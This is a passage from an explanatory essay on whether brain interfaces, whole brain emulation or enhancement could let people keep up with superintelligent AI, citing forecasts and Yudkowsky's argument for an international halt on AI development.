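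Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil advises, is at an earlier stage. Its users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would use the particles to read from or stimulate brain cells. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and that the cap it showed in September was a non-working mock-up. The technology is years away from leaving the laboratory, if it ever does.

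A device that needs no surgery could spread much faster than one that does, so these companies address a real obstacle, though not the 10-bit limit, if there is one.

OpenAI also says that AI will speed up Merge Labs' research. This is probably the best reason to think that merging could catch up, because progress in AI would then lead to progress in brain interfaces. But if inventing a good enough implant requires an AI scientist far better than any human, then AI will already have overtaken people by the time anyone can have one. Merging might still be worthwhile, though people would have to rely on the AI being safe in the meantime.

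### Whole brain emulation

Uploading would remove the limit on speed, since a copied brain could run on faster hardware. To make an upload, scientists would need to map a brain, work out how each part behaves, and run the result on a computer.

Mapping has made the most progress. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Imaging a cubic millimetre of human brain in enough detail to trace its connections produced 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger, so imaging it at the same level of detail would produce over a billion terabytes.

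More storage and faster microscopes may solve that problem. But a wiring map does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience, and a copy without this information might lack the person's memories. Biologists published the wiring of a tiny worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later they still cannot simulate all of its behavior on a computer.

Simulations have become much larger, though. One team used the fly map to build a simple model of the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, it correctly predicted which other cells would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. They built it from data on many mice, so it models a typical mouse cortex rather than copying a particular individual's,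 as an upload would have to.

### How fast AI is moving

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. By May 2026, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Others expect slower progress. In a June 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median for forecasters with the best records was 2047. The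 philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

We can't directly compare METR's hours of work, which measure how much AI can do, with Neuralink's bits a second, which measure how fast a person can give a computer instructions. Neuralink's record rose by 9 per cent, but even if it doubled every four months, the person giving the instructions would be no more intelligent.

If the fast forecasts for superintelligent AI are right, merging will almost certainly come too late. The slow forecasts leave more than twenty years, which might be enough time to develop safe implants that healthy people want. Implants that improve their thinking would also require discoveries about the brain that nobody has made yet, so merging first is possible under the slow forecasts but not likely.

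### Building a new mind or upgrading an old one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we should expect superintelligent AI to arrive before merging because building a new mind is easier than upgrading a brain. He compares this to building a jumbo jet from scratch, which is easier than enlarging a living bird to the same size and having it fly. His point is that the enlarged bird would take much longer to build than the jet, whereas the bird in Wiblin's reply to Buterin would slow down an aircraft that already existed.

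AI developers can choose any design that works, run thousands of experiments at once and throw away the failures, whereas surgeons have to work with a brain that evolved for other purposes, in a patient who must survive every experiment. Medical trials take years for good reasons, while a software company can release several models in a year.

The bird comparison is somewhat unfair to enhancement, because a bird can already fly and a person is already intelligent. An enhancement only has to add to that intelligence, and even a modest gain among the people working on AI safety could be useful. But merging is supposed to let people compete with a superintelligence, and a modest gain would not be enough for that.

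Uploading offers a stronger reply, because people can copy a thing without understanding it. Someone who can't read Chinese can still photocopy a page of it. If a scan captured enough detail, technicians could likewise reproduce a brain in a different material and run it faster, without redesigning it or knowing how it thinks.

To upload a brain, technicians would need to know which of its features to copy. Nobody knows exactly which features matter, and research on the worm C. elegans suggests that copying the wiring alone is not enough. Technicians would therefore need to understand the brain's parts quite well, even if they never understood the whole. Some of that knowledge might also help AI developers, who could use a mechanism found in the brain long before anyone had copied a whole one. Research on uploading could therefore make superintelligent AI arrive sooner.

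### Delaying AI so that people can catch up

If AI is likely to arrive first, one response is to slow it down. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI by international agreement, and to use the time to make people more intelligent. The enhanced people would have to be clever and careful enough to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, or to recognise that they couldn't. This is a much easier target than the one Musk has set, because they wouldn't have to outcompete a superintelligence, and it needs only some people to be enhanced.

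The delay might have to be long. Suppose superintelligence is 10 years away, and a useful enhancement is 15 years away with help from ever better AI but 30 years away without it. Halting AI progress would remove that help, so the delay would have to last 20 years rather than 5. Governments could shorten it by exempting narrow systems, such as those that decode speech, if inspectors could tell them apart from banned systems. Genetic enhancement would be slow in any case, because a child born with improved genes would need about twenty years to become a researcher.

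Few supporters of merging can accept this plan without giving up their premise that nobody can stop AI. If governments enforced a halt, people might still want enhancement, but they could take the time to test it properly.

The plan also depends on what the enhanced people do. Smarter researchers could build AI more safely, but they could also build it faster, and some would probably want to. The halt would have to stop them too, and by then they might be more intelligent than the officials enforcing it.
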